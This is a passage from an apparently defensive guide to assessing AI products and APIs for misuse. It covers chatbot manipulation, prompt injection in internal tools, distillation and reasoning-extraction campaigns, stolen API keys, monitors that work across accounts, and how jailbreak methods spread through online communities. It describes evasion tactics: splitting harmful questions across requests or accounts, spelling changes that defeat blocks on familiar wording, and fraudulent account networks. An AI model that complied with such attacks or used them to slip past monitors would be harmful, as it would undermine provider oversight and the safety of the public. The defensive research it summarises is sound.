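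Better models may be harder to manipulate, but this is not guaranteed. When agents had to do the same 50 tasks from the beginning, Claude Opus 4.5 was capable enough to carry out 83% of the attacks that the researchers could score. Its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 25 of the 50 attacks and fell for the rest.

### Chatbots that customers can use

A chatbot on a company's website may have access to some of the same systems as an internal tool, but its users are strangers. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, found that its ChatGPT-based sales chatbot would do things unrelated to cars, such as writing code. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and call the offer legally binding. He posted a screenshot on X, where millions of people saw it. Nobody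 got a car at that price, but others tried their own versions, and the chatbot soon went offline.

As with Lee Luda, a private conversation reached the public through a screenshot. An assessor should therefore estimate R, the number of viewers in the payoff model, from how funny or shocking an answer would be on social media, not from how many people can see the chat window.

The damage stayed small because the chatbot could only talk. If it had been able to issue refunds, change bookings or look up other customers, it would have attracted thieves as well as pranksters, and thieves would not have publicised what they did. A company can limit both kinds of abuse by giving the chatbot no access to internal files, restricting it to a few subjects, and having ordinary software or a member of staff set every price. It should also keep a record of the chatbot's replies, since anyone can fake a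 screenshot.

### Questions to ask of an internal tool

- Which outsiders can get text in front of it? Invoices, CVs, calendar invitations and shared documents are easy to forget. A tester can send a harmless instruction from an outside address, wait for an employee to use the tool normally, and see whether it obeys.

- Can one answer draw on both a stranger's email and confidential files? If so, the assessor should ask what stops the first from directing the use of the second. A sentence in the system prompt is not enough.

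- How can information get out? The list should cover links and images in answers as well as emails and shared folders. Rules outside the model should block destinations the company hasn't approved.

- What could an intruder do with the tool from a stolen laptop that the employee's own account doesn't already allow? Any difference needs a good reason, and so does any permission that the company loosened to make the tool work.

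- Do the people who approve its actions notice bad ones? Mix a few harmful requests with a day's ordinary ones and count how many get through.

- What has it remembered, and who put it there? Staff who choose suppliers should check their saved memories before a large purchase.

- If a researcher reported a flaw like EchoLeak tomorrow, could the company cut off outside content that afternoon? The supplier's fix may take months.

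- Would an employee who had just done something foolish with the tool tell anyone? Asking a few of them privately is likely to be more informative than reading the policy.

- If customers can use it too, what is the worst thing it could do for someone who never posts a screenshot?

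## Assessing access through an API

An API lets software send requests to a model continuously, and only the customer needs to see the answers. This suits attackers with money and patience. In the payoff model, automation made success almost certain for an attacker whose method worked only once in a thousand attempts. Such an attacker avoids publicity, like the thieves described earlier.

The provider knows who pays for each account but may not know who is using the model. An attacker can open accounts with false details, buy access from a reseller or steal a real customer's key.

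Answers that each look harmless can also add up to a loss for the provider. If a rival collects a million good answers and trains a competing model on them, the provider loses something valuable, even though it would have willingly sold any one of those answers. An attack success rate is a poor measure of this loss. An estimate of how much one actor could collect before the provider noticed is more useful.

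### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

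| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted to copy | Evidence that connected the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer, understanding images | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
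| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy honest developer could easily reach. A per-account limit would therefore have had to be very low to stop the campaigns. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

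Individual requests were often unremarkable. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also send. It became suspicious only because hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider should therefore watch closely just after a launch, when its staff know least about how customers normally use the model.

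Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Closing such a network also cuts off people who only wanted help with their own work. It may not stop the distillers for long, since Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

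Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in an April 2026 memo that such campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

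#### OpenAI's case and the agencies' advisory

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes while working through a task. Customers normally see only the final answer and perhaps a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the model through their conversations with it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

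OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's attributions either, although Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services.

Earlier that month, three US agencies had extended the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled several Claude models and GPT-5, with aims that included better software engineering and customer service dialogue. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development.

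Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, among the models that Moonshot distilled. An assessor shouldn't rely on the advisory for exact dates or models, though these problems don't refute its main accusation.

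### The argument over theft

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the technique is common, but objects that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

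When Anthropic first made its accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The Decoder was less sympathetic to the American companies. It reported that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft and added, "yes, you read that right." Many writers and artists say AI developers trained on their work without asking.

The complaint about false accounts is easier to accept than the broader claim of theft. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false details deceives the provider, however they use the answers. It is much less settled whether a company owns what its model writes, or how far it can stop a paying customer from learning from that output.

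There is also disagreement about how much the accused companies gained from distillation. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was far from the only factor in the competition (Toner, 2026, adapted from her testimony the previous year). The agencies' phrase "critical core" is much stronger. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

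Anthropic's own numbers partly support the doubters. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total, which seems small for the core of a company's work. But DeepSeek may have used other providers or accounts that Anthropic never recognised, and a small amount of good training data can have a large effect. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

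Anthropic and OpenAI also object on safety grounds, because a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI tested part of this argument by training copies of the same small model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or its summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). This shows that abilities can pass from one model to another, but it doesn't show how often anyone has misused a distilled model. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

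### Anthropic's defences

By October 2026 Anthropic had concentrated its defences on Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports the company's comparison of two distilled models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a copy worse, but a distiller can still learn a good deal from summaries.

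Anthropic first restricted access to Claude's reasoning. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit Claude's record of a conversation when they use certain new models, which blocks one way to repeatedly attempt extraction. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning is available only to the organisation that made the original request.

The company also introduced a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 1,000 out of a million honest requests. If one request in 10,000 were a real attempt and the classifier caught them all, about nine in ten of the requests it blocked at that rate would come from honest customers.

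On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards. It also imposes tighter limits on accounts that keep sending such requests. In the payoff model, this raises the cost of each failed attempt. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that an honest customer whose request is blocked can also be charged without getting an answer.

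Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. It says that turning away distillers meant giving up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. An assessor should take this conflict of interest seriously, because distillers are paying customers and a provider short of money may not try hard to detect them.

#### The 90% to 99% estimate

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that the new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. A 90% reduction would still leave distillers with a tenth of the data they used to get, ten times as much as a 99% reduction would.

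The estimate is also narrower than "data" suggests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic was counting the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. A distiller who collected ordinary answers instead might have lost much less.

Anthropic also cannot measure distillation it fails to recognise. Suppose distillers took 100 units of reasoning a week, and the company could see 80 of them. If it cut those 80 to 0.8 while the hidden 20 continued, it would report a 99% reduction when the true figure was 79%. The real gap is probably smaller, because defences that apply to every request would also affect some of the hidden distillers.

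#### OpenAI's test results

In November OpenAI published results for its own defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, so the result depends on how well those models imitate people who adapt their methods over months.

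A success rate of 0.2% would offer little protection against someone who needs a single forbidden answer, because 1,000 independent attempts would give that person about an 86% chance of getting it. But a distiller needs a great many pieces of reasoning, and the same number of attempts would yield only about two, compared with 540 before. Low success rates therefore protect much better against distillation than against most other attacks.

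新智元 reports that OpenAI also closes whole networks of linked accounts, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Many bans might mean that detection is good or that attackers can replace accounts easily. An assessor would learn more from how long a typical fraudulent account lasts and how much it collects before it is banned.

### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

Some attackers want forbidden content rather than ordinary answers in bulk. If they use a stolen API key, the bill and the suspicion fall on the key's owner. In February 2025, Microsoft described one such group, which it calls Storm-2139. Members found customers' keys exposed in public sources and used them to access AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

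Microsoft divided the people involved into creators, providers and users. Creators built tools for abusing the services. Providers adapted and supplied the tools, often at several levels of service and price. Users produced the forbidden content, which included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft had already sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in December 2024, and later named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

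With this division of labour, the person who makes a harmful image needs no technical skill and no key of their own. Banning that person does little because the people who run the tools can find another customer. Acting against those people and their tools can disrupt many users at once. After Microsoft seized a website that the group relied on, some members began to blame one another.

Closing the account that sent the requests may punish a victim, since the stolen key belongs to a real business that may need the model to serve its customers. The provider should cancel the key, tell the owner and help replace it. It can also search public code for exposed keys before criminals find them.

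Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent case. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, stole one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the victim's identity more carefully when it opened the account would have made no difference.

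The owner of a key can often notice a theft more easily than the provider can, because the owner knows what its software should be doing. If a bakery's ordering system starts writing code at three in the morning, the bakery can tell that something is wrong. Spending limits, alerts and keys that expire also help. A key that lasted only a week would have ended the ShinyHunters case about two weeks sooner, unless the attackers could also steal its replacement.

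### Monitoring an account's history

A monitor that judges each request alone can miss an attacker whose requests look ordinary. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using 50 harmful biology questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when the researchers asked directly, and 50.6% when they spread each question over several harmless-looking requests. The best conventional jailbreak they tried reached 18.7%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

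The researchers argue that a provider needs to track a customer's use under a stable account or identifier. They cite people who used AI to apply for remote jobs under false identities. A single request for a cover letter is no cause for concern, but an account that applies for dozens of jobs under different names deserves a closer look. With this history, a provider can stop that customer without making the model refuse everyone's requests for cover letters.

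An attacker can avoid this check by changing accounts. The provider then has to compare requests from customers who appear unrelated.

### Monitoring across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step monitor that makes this comparison while requests are still arriving.

1. An ordinary monitor, itself a language model, reads each request with its context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

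2. The system converts the text into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.

3. It compares e with the centre cⱼ of each existing group of requests and chooses the group with the largest product e · cⱼ. If even the best match falls below a set threshold, the request starts a new group.

4. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. When enough weak signals build up there, or the new request looks suspicious by itself, a second monitor reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

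As an invented example of the fourth step, suppose a single request triggers a review if it scores at least 0.8, and a group triggers one if its three highest scores total more than 1.5. Three accounts send requests that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. None would trigger a review alone, but together they total 1.6, so the second monitor reviews all three.

The groups also make the system fast enough to use. If a service has 100,000 past conversations in 500 groups, the monitor makes 500 comparisons for a new request instead of 100,000. Only a small share of requests go to the second monitor, which is slower and more expensive.

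#### Results and their limits

Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated cyberattacks that used several accounts. An ordinary monitor caught these only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor caught them after about 30% fewer steps by the attacker. If the ordinary monitor detected an attack after 20 steps, the new one would detect it after about 14. In a break-in, that might mean catching an attacker who has found a way in but hasn't yet copied the data.

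About 99% of the traffic had negligible extra delay. On a service with ten million requests a day, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 requests, which could still annoy many people.

The researchers also simulated the traffic, hiding the attacks among records of ordinary coding and web tasks, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to one, about 1% of the conversations were harmful, which is probably far more than on a real service. The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of ordinary traffic grew very large. A big provider should therefore expect less than a 30% improvement until it has tested the method on its own traffic.

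Testers with full knowledge of the system spent two months trying to defeat it, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The researchers were surprised that the system also caught standard jailbreaks. It did so because attackers tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts. The system could therefore be useful against methods that people copy from a shared list.

The monitor would need changes to catch distillers. The researchers designed its suspicion scores for cyberattacks, so a request for data analysis would score close to zero however many accounts sent it. A provider could instead score the features that Anthropic noticed, such as high volume, repetition and a narrow range of subjects.

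Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that if a service cannot link accounts, monitors that read only the requests cannot reliably stop misuse spread over several accounts without placing an unacceptable burden on honest users.

### Linking accounts without punishing honest customers

A provider can look for links in payment details, network addresses, timing and patterns of use. All of these can also produce false matches.

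| Signal | What it may reveal | Honest customers who can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts share a payment method | One buyer behind many names | A consultancy that keeps a separate account for each client |
| Requests arrive at the same moments | Software that divides work between accounts | Companies whose daily reports all start at midnight |
| Accounts share a network address | One operator | A university, or people who use the same privacy service |
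| Requests have nearly the same wording | Large-scale harvesting | Students doing the same exercise |
| A new account immediately uses its full allowance | A fraudulent or resold account | A start-up on the day its product becomes popular |

A match on several signals is more convincing than a match on one, unless they all have the same innocent cause. Students in one classroom, for instance, share an address, a timetable and an exercise. Before closing a whole network, a provider should have a person examine a sample of the accounts, and should offer a quick way to appeal.

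Secret countermeasures need even more care. The US agencies recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. A customer suspected by mistake may then receive subtly worse code or medical information and never find out, whereas a customer blocked by mistake can complain. The agencies also say that the accused companies test the quality of the responses to detect such measures, so it might be the honest customers who fail to notice them.

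Providers can share what they learn, since an attacker may split its work among several of them. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. But if the shared indicators contain a mistake, an honest business could lose access to every major model at once and not know whom to ask.

### Identity checks, privacy and access

Sun and colleagues name reliable identity linkage and a cost for each new identity among the possible remedies, but acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. Some legitimate users, such as a journalist investigating a government, have good reasons not to hand over a passport. Others lack the right documents or live where the provider can't verify them. The provider also has to store what it collects, and stored identities attract hackers, as happened under South Korea's real-name law.

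Stricter checks may burden the people with the least money more than a large bank, which can easily supply its registration papers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. A student or a two-person company might use the same routes to get access they could not otherwise afford.

A reasonable compromise is to ask customers for more information as their use grows. Someone who sends a few dozen requests a month might need only a payment card, while a customer who wants to send millions would have to identify its business and explain what it is building. If unverified accounts could make no more than 100 requests in total, collecting 16 million exchanges would take 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000.

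Whether the limit deters anyone depends on the price of an account. At an invented price of $5, the extra accounts would raise the bill from $120,000 to $800,000, which a well-funded company might still pay. If better checks raised the price to $50, the bill would be $8 million. The limit also makes the operation easier to detect, because 160,000 accounts are harder to run without leaving shared traces.

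Even a perfect identity check can identify only the paying customer, not the people behind a reseller or a thief with a stolen key. A provider can require resellers to give each user a separate code that doesn't reveal their name. The provider could then tell one heavy user from a thousand light ones, while the reseller would hold the personal details. This works only if the reseller is honest, so the provider should also check for large differences between the reseller's claimed business and its traffic.

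Monitoring across accounts creates a privacy risk, because the provider compares requests from hospitals, law firms and other businesses that expect confidentiality. The provider can reduce that risk by keeping only suspicious requests, deleting them after a fixed period and limiting which staff may read them. Customers whose agreements bar the provider from storing their requests need separate treatment. Such an agreement would appeal to an attacker, so the provider has good reason to verify those customers more thoroughly than the rest.

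### Questions to ask of an API deployment

- How much could one actor collect in a month? A tester can open 20 accounts with the provider's permission, run harmless but repetitive requests through them, and record when anyone notices.

- Does monitoring cover every route to the model? Customers may also reach it through cloud companies and resellers, and the provider may see much less of that traffic.

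- How quickly can the provider cancel a stolen key, and can it do so without shutting down the owner's whole business?

- What happens to an honest customer after a false match? Ask for the number of successful appeals and the time they took. If nobody has ever won one, the appeal process may be at fault.

- What would a success rate of 0.2% mean for this attacker? For a distiller it may be low enough. For someone who needs one dangerous answer, it may not be.

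- Who loses income when the provider bans a large customer? If the sales team can delay a ban, the assessor should find out how often it has.

- Has the provider tested its monitor on its own traffic at full volume? Results from a small simulation are likely to be too optimistic.

- If the customer's product is a public bot or a group-chat assistant, who assesses that product? The API provider may assume that the customer does it, while the customer assumes that the model is already safe.

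## Following how attack methods spread between communities

People often develop an attack in one place and use it in another. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a public Reddit thread, since deleted, where users exchanged techniques for getting AI chatbots to produce revealing pictures of real women. People then used the techniques in chats that were not public. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* similarly describes a Telegram group that worked on getting around the safeguards of Grok, which runs on a different service.

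An assessor needs to watch both the operator's logs and the forums, and usually several sources of each kind. The logs reveal a method only once people are already using it, and the forums contain many methods without showing whether anyone has tried them on this product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", and that some actors use several AI models for one operation.

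### The first large map

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly by using the labels users had given their own posts.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by measuring how many single-character changes would turn each one into each of the others. They linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an algorithm then sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but each one is a set of similar texts rather than a group of people, so strangers can contribute to the same one. Because the measure compares characters and not ideas, it would put a translated prompt in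 a different group from the original.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts, reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The large ones involved 24 accounts, reached seven sources and lasted 208 days.

Most jailbreaks appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. But from September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts each month, and two of the newer large families appeared only on one website, FlowGPT. An assessor who learned in the spring to watch Reddit and Discord would have missed these families in the autumn.

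The 23-day average is based on when the researchers first saw methods in the places they monitored. A method may have circulated elsewhere for weeks before that, so the figure is too rough to set a deadline by, though it gives some idea of the order of events.

### Secrecy and fame

One family spread much more slowly. Shen and colleagues first saw it on Discord on 3 April 2023, and it took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, they found members explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They think the delay may have been intentional. They last saw the family on 9 September, 17 days after it reached Reddit. That timing is consistent with the members' fears, although one case isn't enough to show that publicity ended the family.

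Someone who publishes an attack method may win admirers, but the AI's developer can read the post too. Suppose 5,000 people use a public method once a day for the five days before the developer blocks it, for a total of 25,000 uses. If 20 members of a closed group use a secret method once a day for 142 days, the total is only 2,840. The public method probably does more harm overall, but each member of the closed group gets 142 uses instead of five.

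In 2023, well-known attack prompts at first lost surprisingly little of their effectiveness. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the large families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, although some of these prompts had been public for months. It fell to 10.3% on the November version.

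Even then, OpenAI seems to have blocked familiar wording more than the underlying methods. The November version refused to add one and one when the question came with a known jailbreak, but small spelling changes raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Three obscure prompts from the smaller families also still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord.

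### PrompTrend

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, gathered 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025. Discord accounted for 42.9%, Reddit 31.3%, GitHub 18.2% and security forums the rest. The researchers describe the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but they did not follow the prompts over time. Their figures therefore show where they found each prompt, which may not be where it began.

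They altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded.

| Source of the prompt | All nine models | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Prompts from Discord relied mostly on psychological persuasion, which worked better on the Claude models of the time. Prompts from GitHub were more technical and worked slightly better on OpenAI's models. The differences are small, and newer models have since replaced all nine that were tested, so the table can't show which site an operator should watch today. It does suggest that the choice depends on the model, since few of the 71 alterations worked well on both companies' models.

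A low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. GPT-4.5 was the most resistant model, with a success rate of 0.6%, but 198 prompts in 71 versions each make 14,058 attempts, so about 84 succeeded. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because in a smaller set of tests Gasmi and colleagues report success rates of 11.3% for prompts they rated low-risk and 16.9% for those they rated moderate, which are hard to reconcile with 2.0% overall.

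### How votes ranked methods on JailbreakChat

JailbreakChat was a public website that collected jailbreaks in 2023. Visitors submitted prompts, and logged-in users voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first, so a newcomer could find a popular method in seconds.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reconstructed the rankings from 188 archived copies of the site. They took the day on which a prompt received the most net votes as the day it went viral. They then modelled two kinds of user. A novice chooses among the well-known prompts, while an experienced user follows whatever is rising. If prompt i has vᵢ net votes, the chances of choosing it are

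novice: vᵢ / Σvⱼ

experienced user: vᵢ′ / Σvⱼ′

where vᵢ′ is the rate at which its votes are growing, and negative values count as zero.

Suppose an old prompt has 1,000 net votes and gains two a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 18 a day. A novice would pick the old prompt 91% of the time, and an experienced user would pick the new one 90% of the time. If there are as many novices as experienced users, each prompt would get about half of the use, even though the old one has ten times as many votes. Someone watching only the top of the list would badly underestimate how much the new prompt is used.

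Piet and colleagues assumed these rules and did not observe what users chose. People who have moved on from a method may also never return to change their votes, so a high total is an unreliable sign that the method still works, and a sudden rise in votes is more useful to a defender.

### What outsiders can't see

Both datasets are biased toward groups that are easy to find. Shen and colleagues located Discord servers through a public directory and examined the 20 with the most members. Gasmi and colleagues covered public forums in English. A small closed group, or one that writes in Korean or Russian, may have developed a method long before the method appeared in either dataset. Discord's large share could partly reflect how open its servers were to the researchers.

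*TeleHunt* (2026) gives some idea of how much a search can miss. It followed links between Telegram groups and identified 3,471 communities concerned with cybercrime in general. Most were public or easy to enter, as one would expect from a search that can only follow the links it finds. Searches from different starting points seldom led to the same groups.

It is worrying when two searches find few of the same groups, because both have probably missed many others. If two independent searches each find 100 groups and 80 are the same, there are probably about 125 groups in all (100 × 100 / 80). If only ten are the same, the estimate rises to 1,000. Even that would be too low if some groups are well hidden from both searches.

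Public communities can also disappear. In December 2025 Reddit banned its main jailbreaking forum, which had more than 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025). X announced new terms explicitly forbidding jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. A domain record on urlert shows that someone registered a new site for the Reddit community on 20 December, two days after PiunikaWeb's report. Such a ban makes methods harder for newcomers to find, but it also removes a convenient place for defenders to look for them.

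### Have stronger safeguards changed the picture?

The best recent evidence suggests that public attack methods now stop working much sooner than they used to. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026. It found that early success with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Working methods became harder to find and usually lasted "a week or a few days". In 2026 the methods grew more elaborate, and one combined two companies' models with specialist software.

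These lifetimes come from forum posts, not repeated tests. Someone with a reliable private method has good reason to keep quiet, so complaints will be overrepresented. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about people who use AI successfully for coding, but argue that many of them would still want to boast about or sell their methods, so real breakthroughs should have left more traces. That argument is persuasive for a forum where reputation brings customers, but weaker for a closed group like the one on Discord.

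The safeguards also seem to have affected who can take part. Amateurs dominated in 2023, when 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data did so only once. The Reddit forum grew about seventeenfold between that study and the ban, so interest has hardly faded. But Hughes and colleagues found that inexperienced users get little from these tools, while skilled users mostly want help with ordinary programming, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

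Some frustrated users have moved to open models that run on their own computers. These are slower and less capable, but nobody can patch them from outside. They suit people who want forbidden text and don't care which model writes it, but they don't help someone who wants to embarrass a particular company through its bot or reach the files that bot can read. An operator therefore can't assume that those attackers have left too.

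Others can pay somebody else to do the work:

- Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.
- Kriminal, a subscription chatbot with a public price list, resells jailbroken access to Grok, according to Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.
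- Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes Luciferus, a subscription that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum.

The buyer of such a service doesn't need to see the jailbreak, and the seller has good reason to hide it, so an assessor may find an advertisement but no method to test. Some advertisements are also misleading. The apparent developers of one famous criminal chatbot admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and Hughes and colleagues saw more scams in 2026 involving fake access to Claude.

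### A procedure for tracking methods

#### What to watch

A small team can start by monitoring a few communities that discuss its model, one or two sites that sell access, and its own logs. The team needs to review this list monthly, because communities close and move.

Accounts that repeatedly share jailbreaks deserve more attention than the number of posts. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active one refined 36 prompts across three Discord servers and quickly adapted them to new models. Prices are also worth recording. Hughes and colleagues suggest that sellers' prices for forbidden images could indicate how well safeguards work, since images that are harder to produce should cost more.

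Staff should follow the law and each site's rules, and collect no more about individuals than they need.

#### Logging the first sighting

The log should distinguish between when a method appeared and when the team noticed it. An invented entry might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Earliest post found | 3 March, public Discord server |
| When the team noticed it | 9 March |
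| Signs of an earlier origin | The author says a friend sent it |
| Model and product it targets | A rival's private assistant |
| Evidence that it works | Two screenshots, no test |
| Requests for secrecy | None |
| Later sightings | Reddit, 12 March |
| First similar request in the operator's logs | 11 March |

The exact wording belongs in a separate file with restricted access. Otherwise the log becomes a convenient collection of working attacks.

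#### Retesting on the operator's own system

A screenshot from another product is weak evidence about this one. Even models trained in the same way can fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on all twelve models in one comparison. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model that resists attacks in its default state may not resist them in other states. The test should therefore use a private copy of the real product, with its system prompt, tools and usual context.

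1. Make the harmful requests without the method first. On *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, but three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Without this comparison, a tester may blame the method for a weakness that was already there.

2. Separate the method from the request that came with it, and try it with others. Piet and colleagues use ten requests, each for a different kind of harm, and count how many kinds appear in the answers. Five or more indicate a general-purpose jailbreak. If the model keeps answering the original request, only one kind appears.

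3. Repeat each test. Shen and colleagues asked every question five times with each prompt, but even that can miss a method that seldom works. If a method works 10% of the time, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, five attempts 59%, ten attempts 35% and thirty attempts 4%.

4. Try it again after every change to the model or its instructions. Gasmi and colleagues propose further tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, a schedule they have not yet put into practice. Detectors need the same attention, since one trained only on old attacks gradually misses more new ones.

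#### Estimating the time left

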